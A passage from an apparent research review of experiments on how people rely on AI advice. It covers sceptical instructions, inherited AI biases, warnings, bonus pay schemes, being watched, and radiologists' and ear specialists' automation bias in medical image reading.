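The rise in the first row was significant (p = .007), and the fall in the second was not (p = .52). Accuracy rose by about three points. This result is somewhat better than what Casolin and colleagues found with similar images, because people took more right advice without clearly becoming worse at rejecting wrong advice. But Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of reasons on right and wrong advice, so they caution against concluding that reasons helped people tell the two apart. They also cite an analysis of many earlier experiments in which AI advice improved people's performance and explanations added no further improvement.

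They mention one exception, a study in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. As in the maze result, the explanation contained something a reader could catch. GPT-5.1's reasons were less likely to help people catch a wrong answer, because it wrote each one to support the verdict it had just given. In the sparrow study, people could check the AI's features against the photograph, but seeing the features without being able to change them did not help people reject wrong labels.

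## How do experience, pay and being watched change reliance?

In most of the experiments described so far, people used an unfamiliar AI for a few minutes and earned a small payment. People who use such a tool at work have seen it make mistakes, have a particular reason to get answers right, and may have a manager who can see how often they accept its advice. Researchers have varied these conditions separately, and some change reliance more than most kinds of explanation do.

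### Advice that gets worse and then better

For *Interacting with fallible AI*, two psychologists at Paderborn University had 131 people each classify 216 pictures twice, first alone and then with advice. Some people sorted geometric shapes into two types, using rules about colour, outline and proportions that they had practised. Others judged whether photographs of faces and everyday objects were real or AI-generated. The researchers ran both tasks in a laboratory (61 people) and online (70 people).

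The researchers made up the advice and changed its quality partway through. All participants read that the AI did well in tests but could make some errors. One group's instructions simply encouraged them to use its classifications. The other group also read that human intuition is a useful guide to possible errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

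| | Pictures 1–72 | Pictures 73–144 | Pictures 145–216 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How often the AI was right | 90% | 75%, then 60%, then 45% | 90% |
| $d'$, neutral instructions | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| $d'$, sceptical instructions | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Approximate share of right answers | 84% | 75% | 84% |

Here $d'$, a measure from signal detection theory, shows how well people told the two classes of picture apart, not how well they told right advice from wrong. The last row converts $d'$ to the accuracy of someone who favours neither class.

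The sceptical instructions did not help. $d'$ rose by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the neutral group between the session without advice and the session with it. The sceptical group benefited slightly less from correct advice, and any reduction in the harm from wrong advice was small enough to be due to chance. Only one of the four versions of the experiment, the shapes task in the laboratory, showed the expected benefit, and the online version of the same task showed the reverse.

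Performance recovered completely once the advice improved. The researchers had expected people to do better after the bad phase than before it, because seeing so many errors would teach them to recognise wrong advice. Research on algorithm aversion suggests instead that people would turn against the AI. Neither happened, perhaps because one in ten pieces of advice had been wrong from the start and people already knew the AI was fallible.

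People's trust ratings did not return to their earlier level, but it is unclear whether they had risen or fallen. The researchers report in the abstract that trust rose after the advice got worse, but in the results section that it fell.

Judging by their answers in the earlier session, people seemed to switch to right advice 74% of the time and to wrong advice 35% of the time. These figures exaggerate the AI's influence, because people don't always classify a picture the same way twice. People working alone were right on about two-thirds of the pictures. If they had ignored the AI and answered each picture independently of their earlier answer, they would have appeared to switch to right advice about two-thirds of the time and to wrong advice about a third of the time. Real answers are more consistent than that, because some pictures are easy for a person every time.

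A safer comparison uses all the pictures. On pictures the AI got right, people's answers matched the AI's 66% of the time without advice and 86% with it. On pictures it got wrong, they matched 33% of the time without advice and 45% with it. The advice therefore seems to have corrected more than half of people's mistakes where the AI was right, and turned a little under a fifth of their right answers wrong where it was not. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since people who sorted shapes trained again before the second session.

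### Repeating the AI's mistakes without the AI

The AI in the Paderborn experiment made its errors at random, so people could not learn a pattern from them. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used an AI that made a consistent error and tested whether people would keep making that error without the AI.

Participants judged whether pictures of made-up tissue samples showed a fictitious disease. Each sample was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. For half the participants, mostly dark cells meant disease, and for the rest, mostly light cells did. The AI was right about 50 of the 60 samples and wrong about all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

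These mistakes were easy to catch. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, people working alone misclassified an average of 0.7 of the ten samples, while people who saw the AI's advice misclassified 2.2. Two further experiments, with 199 and 197 online participants, added a phase in which people who had used the AI worked without it. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

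| Group | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

About half of the errors persisted in Experiment 2 and nearly all in Experiment 3. The last row shows that people who had first classified 40 samples well by themselves still followed the AI's wrong advice as often as people with no such practice. Many people made these errors despite knowing the AI was fallible. In Experiment 2, 58% of the AI group said they had noticed it make mistakes, as did 81% of participants in Experiment 3.

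Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have been slow to start looking carefully again once the AI was off, or may have learned a new rule from its labels. The errors favour the second explanation. If people had been careless, they should also have misclassified the equally difficult samples with 60% dark cells, which the AI had labelled correctly, but participants got only 1% or 2% of those wrong.

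People also carried the error over to samples they had never seen with the AI. The second phase of Experiment 2 included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had used the AI put an average of 2.9 of these in the class the AI's error favoured, compared with 2.2 for people who had always worked alone. The difference was larger in Experiment 3 (3.7 compared with 2.7).

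Participants got no feedback during the main task, so the AI's labels were the only hint about whether they were judging the colours correctly. Someone who saw slightly more light cells but kept getting the opposite answer from the AI could reasonably have begun to doubt what she saw. Feedback might have prevented this. The effect also differs from a loss of skill at work, because people stayed accurate on every other kind of sample.

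### Warning people about errors

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) later tested whether a warning would stop people from adopting the AI's error. They used the same kind of task with 175 students in one experiment and 198 and 243 online participants in two others. In the two online experiments, the AI was always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells instead of 40%.

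| What people read beforehand | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
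| Experiment 3: general warning, never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

The percentages again cover only the kind of sample the AI always got wrong. The general warning was that AI systems can make mistakes and can be biased.

In Experiment 1, people who read that 20% of the advice was wrong made the fewest errors, but the difference between them and people who read the equivalent "80% correct" was not statistically significant. The clearest difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group that read nothing about accuracy, and it was significant only in the later part of the AI phase. The general warning clearly reduced errors in Experiment 2, but in Experiment 3 it made almost no difference while people were using the AI.

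Vicente and Matute conclude from Experiment 3 that the warning still reduced the errors people made afterwards, because unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while warned people did not. This is weak evidence, because one comparison can just reach significance when the other just misses it. When compared directly, warned people had an error rate of 15% and unwarned people 24%, but the difference was not significant. Experiment 2 found a larger difference in the same direction, which makes some protection likely, but the warned group in Experiment 3 still made more than twice as many errors as people who had never seen the AI's advice. The warnings in Experiments 1 and 2 also did not significantly change how people classified the samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

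The warnings in these experiments seem to have helped more than the sceptical instructions at Paderborn, probably for two reasons. Vicente and Matute compared a warning with no warning, whereas both Paderborn groups read that the AI could make errors, so the researchers there compared a mild warning with a stronger one. The tasks also differed in how easily people could act on a warning. Almost anyone who looked closely at a tissue sample could see that the AI was wrong, but people at Paderborn misclassified a third of the pictures by themselves, so being more cautious would have led them to reject some correct advice too.

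### An AI that favours one answer

An AI can also learn a consistent error from its training data. If one class is much more common in the data than the others, the AI tends to choose it too often. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* tested how this affects reliance, using lists of symptoms instead of pictures. The 46 participants diagnosed a cold, influenza or dengue fever with the help of two AIs, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other on about 90% dengue cases.

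Half of each AI's advice was wrong, but people relied much less on the AI trained mostly on dengue. Its average RAIR was 0.12 and its average RSR was 0.75, compared with 0.55 and 0.58 for the balanced AI. The researchers suggest that people noticed the dengue-trained AI's bias and stopped relying on it, even when it was right.

That explanation fits the low RAIR better than it fits the RSR. People who had stopped listening to the advice would have kept nearly all their right answers, but participants gave up a quarter of theirs, on average, after wrong advice. They were about twice as likely to do this as to adopt right advice. This suggests that they also got worse at judging the advice, although their strategies varied so much that the average may not describe any one of them.

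The researchers also looked for base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is. Participants read that colds are the most common human disease, that influenza is common, and that Europe had reported only six locally acquired cases of dengue. Before any advice, they chose dengue less often than a cold, so they had not completely ignored this information. However, they chose influenza about as often as a cold. Compared with the balanced AI's advice, the dengue-heavy AI's advice roughly doubled the odds of their choosing dengue over a cold.

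Over the 60 cases with the dengue-heavy AI, people also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice, while with the balanced AI they became less likely to. The shift toward dengue resembles the inherited errors in the tissue task, but the researchers added this analysis after registering their plans and treat it as exploratory.

These results are harder to interpret because the answer key was based on artificial cases in which the three diseases were equally common, not on a population where dengue was very rare. A participant who rejected a dengue diagnosis because she had read how rare the disease was could therefore lose points for using the base rate sensibly, which would lower her RAIR.

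### Learning the subject from examples

People can also learn something useful from an AI. Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, recruited 100 people to classify four kinds of black bird: American crow, groove-billed ani, shiny cowbird and boat-tailed grackle. After seeing one example of each, participants took a test of eight photographs. They then classified 16 photographs, answering before and after seeing AI advice that was right half the time, and took another eight-photograph test without the AI.

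Half the participants saw only the AI's label. The others also saw photographs of the species the AI had named and the two most similar photographs of its second choice, all correctly labelled. These examples were therefore partly an explanation and partly reference images. When the AI was wrong, its second choice might be the right species.

| | Label only | Label and examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
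| Change in test score, out of 8 | −0.19 | +0.63 |
| RSR | 65% | 75% |
| RAIR | 58% | 66% |

The difference in learning was statistically significant (p = .04). People who saw only labels learned nothing measurable, which is unsurprising because half the labels were wrong and they weren't told which. The differences in RSR and RAIR were not significant, and with 94 people in the final analysis, their margins of error were about 12 and 15 percentage points. But both scores improved, as they would if people had become better at judging the advice and not just more willing to follow it.

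Schemmer and colleagues also examined whether people who learned more relied on the AI more appropriately. After adjusting for scores on the first test, they found that people who improved more had a higher RSR. Those who learned more also took somewhat more right advice (a higher RAIR) if they saw examples (p = .05), but somewhat less if they saw only labels (p = .08). The researchers suspect that people in the label-only group who learned little were copying the AI, which raises RAIR without any understanding.

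These relationships don't show that learning caused better reliance, because people who pay close attention probably both learn more and catch more wrong advice. The group with examples also took longer, about 12.6 minutes compared with 9, so the examples may have worked partly by making people spend more time on each bird.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Checking advice takes effort, and most experiments pay the same for a right answer whether the participant worked it out or copied it. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) argue that this encourages over-reliance even among people who are perfectly rational and know exactly how accurate they and the AI are.

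Suppose a participant earns $\gamma$ for a right answer and loses $\beta$ for a wrong one, and the effort of solving a picture herself is worth $\lambda$ to her. She has a probability $P_H$ of being right if she solves it, and the AI has a probability $P_{AI}$. She does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

If a right answer pays 6p, a wrong answer costs nothing and the effort is worth 0.6p, the last term is 0.1. She should then accept the AI's answer when it has a 60% chance of being right, even if she would have a 70% chance herself, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. Higher stakes reduce this effect, but it disappears only if classifying the picture takes no effort.

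The proposed remedy is a bonus, $\theta$, for solving a picture independently and getting it right. The rule then becomes

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H + \frac{\theta P_H - \lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

The two distortions cancel when $\theta = \lambda / P_H$, so the bonus needed is larger for pictures that take more effort or that people are less likely to classify correctly. With a 60% chance of success and effort valued at the same 0.6p, the bonus would be 1p.

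Holstein and colleagues tested three payment schemes with 180 people, who each classified 30 of the noisy pictures of everyday objects that Tejeda and colleagues had used. The AI was expected to do better than people on ten of the pictures, worse on ten, and equally well on ten. Participants saw how confident the AI was and could either accept its answer or classify the picture themselves. They had five minutes for all 30 pictures, or about ten seconds each.

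| Scheme | Any right answer | Extra for solving it independently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 6p | None |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p on every picture |
| Variable bonus | 3p | 6p, only where the AI's confidence was low |

Participants could earn at most £1.80 under each scheme, so 15 of the 30 pictures carried the extra 6p under the variable bonus.

The variable bonus reduced over-reliance and made people with the AI more accurate. The fixed bonus led people to put the extra money ahead of accuracy. The formula may explain this. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of solving a picture and the effort is again worth 0.6p to her. With a fixed bonus of 3p, she maximises her earnings by solving it herself unless the AI is certain to be right. The fixed bonus therefore removes the incentive to copy the AI too often, but it goes too far and rewards people for copying too rarely.

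In this example, the variable bonus also more than makes up for the effort, but only on pictures where the AI is unsure and copying it is less useful. The bonus may also have worked partly as a signal, because offering it on a particular picture draws attention to the AI's low confidence there. An employer copying the scheme would need an AI that is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If the AI made its worst mistakes confidently, there would be no bonus on the pictures where people most needed a reason to check.

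The pay schemes in other experiments could have similar effects. In the sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues, only the five most accurate people in each group won a bonus. Copying every label was unlikely to win, so anyone who wanted the bonus had to gamble on rejecting a label or two. In the Paderborn experiment, only the best three performers won a bonus, worth €40 in the laboratory version. The people who classified black birds earned an extra 5p for every right answer, with no special reward for beating the AI. Prizes for the top few may therefore make people reject more advice than ordinary pay would, although none of these researchers compared the two.

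### Letting others see who used the AI

People may also avoid advice because of how accepting it would look to others. David Almog tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, the experiment with 50 rounds of blurred pictures. He hired 450 remote workers in the United States, who hoped for a contract extension that depended on an evaluator's feedback. Workers who expected the evaluator to see how much they relied on the AI followed fewer of its recommendations, and so classified fewer pictures correctly. They worried that relying on it heavily would make them seem less confident in their own judgement.

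The evaluator had to judge how accurate the workers would be with the AI's help, so workers had a good reason to take useful advice. They took less of it anyway, which suggests the worry was strong. It also means the workers were not simply misjudging the AI, since someone may know a recommendation is probably right and still reject it to appear independent.

The sparrow participant from the 100-trial example shows how a drop in reliance like this affects the scores. She switched to right advice 15 times and to wrong advice 6 times, and got 79 photographs right. Suppose that, with her manager watching, she switches a third less often, to right advice 10 times and to wrong advice 4 times. Her RAIR falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and her RSR rises from 0.60 to 0.73, but she gets only 76 photographs right. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would conclude that being watched had improved her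 judgement.

Being watched could increase reliance in a workplace where managers reward people for using AI, because accepting advice would then make a better impression than rejecting it. Almog's result is good evidence that an audience can change reliance, but it doesn't show that being watched always reduces it.

### Reporting the conditions with the score

A reliance score therefore describes a person using a particular tool under particular conditions. In the Paderborn experiment, the same people using the same AI would have been judged differently depending on when their reliance was measured. In the middle phase, they classified roughly 75% of the pictures correctly, more than they did alone and more than the AI's average of 60%, so they achieved complementary performance. Before and after that phase, they were right on about 84% and the AI on 90%, so they would have done better to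 copy it. Over the whole session, they and the AI were both right on about 80%.

Researchers should therefore report how much of the advice was wrong, when the wrong advice came, and whether it followed a pattern. In their first experiment, for example, Vicente and Matute included no AI errors in the first ten trials so that people would have some trust in the AI before it failed. An experiment that began with the errors might find less reliance on an equally accurate AI. Separate scores for the early and late trials would show whether people's behaviour had changed, though each score would be less precise. Researchers should also report how people were paid and who could see their answers, because either could explain a difference between two studies that used the same pictures.

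Asking for a first answer on every trial doesn't remove the effect of experience, because earlier advice may already have influenced that answer. Suppose an AI mislabels ten similar photographs in each half of a session. In the first half, a participant initially gets nine of them right, then switches to the AI's wrong label on three. Her RSR is 6 out of 9, or 0.67, and she ends with four mistakes. By the second half she has learned some of the AI's errors, so she initially gets only six right, then switches on two. Her RSR is 4 out of 6, which is still 0.67, but she ends with six mistakes. RSR leaves out the photographs she now gets wrong before seeing the advice. To detect this change, researchers need answers she gave before ever using the AI, or answers from a comparable group that never used it.

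## Do experts reading medical images behave the same way?

Most of the participants so far have been students or online workers. In a reader study, clinicians interpret medical images whose diagnoses the researchers already know, often once alone and once with an AI. Such studies are the closest available test of whether professionals rely on AI the way novices do. The readers have years of training, the images come from real patients, and the diagnoses have often been confirmed by biopsies or years of follow-up.

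Clinicians may read images differently in an experiment than in routine practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 screening mammograms (breast X-rays), half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. In the original screening, radiologists recalled 61% of the women with cancer for further tests (their sensitivity) and cleared 98% of the healthy women (their specificity). When three radiologists read the same images for the study, without AI, they had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%.

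Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in the image set and began to suspect it more readily. The original radiologists also knew about symptoms and past biopsies, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, isolating the effect of an AI in a reader study requires a comparison with unaided readings from the same study.

### Twelve wrong suggestions

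The best-known experiment lacks that comparison. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms and gave them a suggested grade for each, presented as the output of an AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale whose main grades run from 1 (nothing suspicious) to 5 (almost certainly cancer). The suggested grade was right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

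| Radiologists | Right grade after a right suggestion | Right grade after a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but it made a 26-point difference when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

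The gap between the two columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If very experienced radiologists would have graded 65% of the mammograms correctly without suggestions, right suggestions added about 17 points and wrong ones took away about 20. But if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were unusually hard, and these radiologists would have graded only 45% of them correctly without suggestions, the wrong suggestions did no harm. Difficulty is a less plausible explanation for the inexperienced group's 19.8%, because guessing among five grades would give about the same score.

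Without a baseline, the effect of experience is also uncertain. Very experienced radiologists may be better at resisting wrong advice, or they may be better at grading difficult mammograms. In the sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues could at least subtract the mistakes of an unaided group.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, includes this experiment among the evidence that relying on AI can impair doctors' performance. Sánchez concludes that the evidence comes from single studies or limited designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

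### Missed cancers and false alarms

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme in Britain read 60 cases without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas and scores them from 0 to 100. They saw every mark with a score of 10 or more. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed 14 cancers and marked something on 14 healthy women's mammograms.

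| AI's mistake | What the table shows | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed a cancer | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| Marked a healthy breast | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

A typical reader therefore found about ten of the 14 cancers without the AI, but only five or six with it. Both changes in the table were statistically significant.

In the second row, readers cleared more healthy women even though the AI had marked something. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), a news report on the study, concludes that false alarms pose comparatively little risk to radiologists' judgement. This seems to understate the risk, because the median reader still recalled about six in ten of these women. The AI also raised its false alarms on mammograms that people found suspicious without any help.

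The AI's marks may even have reassured some readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they read it alone, and two did so with the AI. The AI had marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used software from the same company and counted a mammogram as suspicious only if it scored at least 40, a threshold chosen to match the specificity of an average screening radiologist. By that standard, the AI's advice was to clear this mammogram, so some of the readers who seemed to reject a false alarm may have been following a low score.

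In that case, both rows could come from the same change, a greater reluctance to recall anyone. The results from Al-Bazzaz and colleagues fit this explanation. When their radiologists read the 758 mammograms again with AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. In the individual readings, they withdrew 168 of their earlier warnings and added only six.

With AI, the radiologists also became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Applying the signal detection formulas to their results gives a $d'$, the measure of this ability, of 1.3 without AI and 1.75 with it. They missed 23 more cancers overall with AI but recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Of the 168 warnings they withdrew, 111 were about healthy women.

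Nearly all of these warnings (161 of 168) were for mammograms they had graded 3, the middle of the scale. They seldom withdrew a warning for a mammogram they had graded 4 or 5. The participants who sorted noisy pictures also adopted the AI's answer most readily when they were unsure of their own.

False alarms can still mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of ratings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% without the AI to 23% with it among inexperienced readers. It fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings, but the pattern matches the one for suggestions that were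 too high in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

Experience may protect more against false alarms than against missed cancers because a false alarm is easier to check. The AI's mark shows the reader where to look, and an experienced reader who has seen thousands of harmless variations can recognise another one. When the AI marks nothing, the reader has to search the whole image to check it.

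### Where readers look

The eye-tracking results offer some evidence that readers search less thoroughly when the AI has missed a cancer. On those cases, Taib and colleagues found that readers' eyes settled on a point 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On the AI's false alarms, readers looked at each point for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). AuntMinnie reports these shorter looks for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false alarms.

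These changes were small, about 6% and 4%, while sensitivity on the missed cancers fell by almost half. Less looking therefore probably explains only part of the fall. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it, and an average rate of eye movements can't rule this out.

Looking less at some parts of an image can also be useful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. This habit would be dangerous when the cancer is in an area the AI has not marked. According to Hall, however, Taib and colleagues saw no change in eye movements when the AI's advice was right, so the two studies don't fully agree.

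The findings of Taib and colleagues come from ten readers with little experience of using AI, one company's software and only six healthy cases that the AI left unmarked. Everyone first read the cases without the AI, and no control group read them twice that way, so some of the change may have come from rereading.

### A first reading and a heatmap

In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (*European Radiology*, 2026), Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested whether the timing of AI advice matters to radiologists and whether an explanation helps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart. They worked alone in the first session, saw an AI's grade in the second, and saw its grade with a heatmap (colour highlighting)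 in the third.

The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's grades up or down by one category. For half of these altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's grade before giving their own. For the other half, they gave a grade first and could then revise it.

| When radiologists saw the wrong grade | Outcome counted | Grade only | Grade and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before giving their own | Followed the AI | 65 of 180 (36%) | 32 of 180 (18%) |
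| After giving their own | Changed a right grade to match the AI's | 61 of 180 (34%) | 31 of 180 (17%) |

The two rows are almost the same, but only the second excludes radiologists who would have chosen the wrong grade anyway. Working alone, the radiologists graded about 86% of the unaltered cases correctly. If they were equally accurate on the altered cases, they started with about 155 correct grades and gave up 61 of them, or 39%.

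So there is no sign here that giving a grade first protected them, nor was there any in the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane still recommends grading first as the cheapest protection against being swayed by the AI's answer. It may have other benefits, such as giving a hospital a record of how often its radiologists and its AI disagree.

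The heatmaps seem to have worked far better than the highlights in the bird experiments, but there are reasons for caution. They came in the last session, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time. The raw counts in the first row also imply a larger effect than the researchers found in their adjusted analysis, with heatmaps cutting the odds of following a wrong grade by 62% rather than 44%.

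The way the researchers created the errors may also have helped. If they altered only the grade and kept the original model's heatmap, the two might not have matched. A radiologist who saw a strongly coloured area beside a reassuring grade would have had a reason for doubt. If a real misreading of the image produced both the grade and the heatmap, the radiologist would not have that clue. Pesapane himself warns in his article on training that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

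Experience only partly protected these radiologists from the AI's errors. When they saw the AI's grade first and had no heatmap, the least experienced followed 42% of the wrong grades and the most experienced followed 30%. Each group had two radiologists, and the difference was seven decisions out of 60. AuntMinnieEurope also reports that the researchers see the experiment as a demonstration that radiologists can be misled, not as an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

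### Named diagnoses in ear images

Choosing between named diagnoses is the medical task most like sorting birds. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear specialists and trainees in South Korea to diagnose 100 photographs taken inside the ear. The main choice was between chronic otitis media (identified by a hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) and neither. The clinicians diagnosed the images alone, then again three months later with an AI that was right on 95 of them. They saw only the AI's diagnoses, with no confidence scores or heatmaps.

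Clinicians' first diagnosis conflicted with the AI's in 499 cases. In 395 of these, their second diagnosis matched the AI's, and 379 of those diagnoses were right. In the other 104 cases, clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis, and their own was right only 33 times.

Yi and colleagues don't report RAIR or RSR, but their counts limit each score to a fairly narrow range. The last two rows below are calculated from those counts.

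| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Right with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Accepted conflicting advice | 66% | 84% | 80% |
| RAIR | 0.77–0.79 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.82–0.84 |
| RSR | 0.85–0.92 | 0.65–0.88 | 0.40–0.62 |

The professors were the best at keeping correct answers when the AI was wrong, and the junior residents were the worst. But the professors also rejected more correct advice than any other group, and the senior residents overtook them. Every group would have done better by copying the AI. The RSR figures are based on at most 18 answers per group, because the AI was wrong on only five images.

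Yi and colleagues noticed that professors sometimes changed a right answer of "neither" to a disease in the second session, and they suggest that the AI may have influenced even experienced clinicians. The study's counts give little support to this. The professors changed 15 right answers to wrong ones, but on at least 13 of these the AI had agreed with their original answer, so they can't have been following its advice on those images.

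Across all 13 clinicians, 33 of the 46 lost right answers were of this kind. Yi and colleagues attribute these to the ordinary tendency to read the same image differently on different days. Some of the apparent acceptances must have the same cause, as in the Paderborn experiment. The residents may also have learned something in three months, so the scores above are only rough.

The clinicians had up to a minute for each image but spent a median of three seconds in both sessions, so if they checked the AI's advice against the image, they did it quickly. The images may also have been clearer than those in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers kept only images on which two specialists had agreed.

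### How experts and novices compare

Wrong advice misleads both groups, and expertise protects people only partly. The bird experts in the study by Morrison and colleagues also gave up many right answers. In most of these medical studies, the least experienced people were the most easily misled.

Skill can also make people slower to accept good advice, as it did with the professors in the ear study. This matters because an AI can be more accurate than specialists on a particular set of images. Less experienced clinicians then have more to gain from its advice. In the ear study, the accuracy gap between professors and junior residents shrank from 24 percentage points to 3.

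However, some radiologists in the medical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed almost ignored their AI. The ear clinicians switched to correct advice about 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the people in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of professional training, because the ear clinicians also had a more accurate AI and a three-month gap between answers.

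The direction of a mistake matters more in medicine than in bird identification. Mistaking a Savannah sparrow for a Le Conte's is no worse than the reverse, so researchers can combine the two mistakes in one score. The mammography studies suggest that an AI can increase missed cancers while reducing unnecessary recalls, and an average over both kinds of wrong advice could hide this.

Experts may also have to find something before they can classify it. A sparrow usually fills much of the photograph, so the AI's label only helps the participant name it. In a mammogram, the AI may point out an abnormality that the reader had missed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave two main reasons, about equally often, for changing their grades after seeing an AI's output: the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked,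 or they trusted it more than their own first judgement. A switch rate counts both as reliance, although in the first case the trainee may have looked again and seen the abnormality for herself. When trainees changed only their confidence, their main reason was trust in the AI.

Graded scales also allow people to follow advice partway. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI. Their estimates moved moderately towards the AI's, and more so under time pressure. More experienced pathologists depended on the AI less. The AI improved performance overall, but experts also abandoned some correct judgements after receiving wrong advice, with an automation bias rate of 7%.

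That 7% isn't comparable with the 36% among the Milan radiologists or with the sparrow participants' mistakes, because it depends on how close researchers decide a percentage estimate must be to count as right. With a wider margin, fewer of the changes would count as errors. On the BI-RADS scale, a radiologist who moves from grade 2 to 3 and one who moves from 1 to 5 have both given up a right answer, but the second has moved much further. Researchers who use graded scales should therefore report how far people moved towards the wrong advice as well as how often.

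## How well do the results predict decisions outside the laboratory?

The clinicians in reader studies had professional training, but their answers could not affect a patient. People may rely on AI differently when a decision has consequences. Even in the laboratory, a small change to the task can reverse a result when the pictures stay the same.

### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave two groups of online workers the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. One group of 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. The other 102 answered the question themselves, and most of them saw the AI's recommendation.

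The AI's explanations showed either four plates it treated as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who predicted the AI's answer saw both kinds of explanation, as did 65 of the people who made their own decisions.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting the AI: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: right predictions | 64% | 64% |
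| Deciding: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding: right answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: right answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answer trusted it significantly more when its explanations showed similar plates than when they listed ingredients, while people who made decisions trusted it significantly more with the lists. The prediction task also showed no sign that the explanations would differ in usefulness, yet people making decisions rejected wrong advice significantly more often when they saw similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

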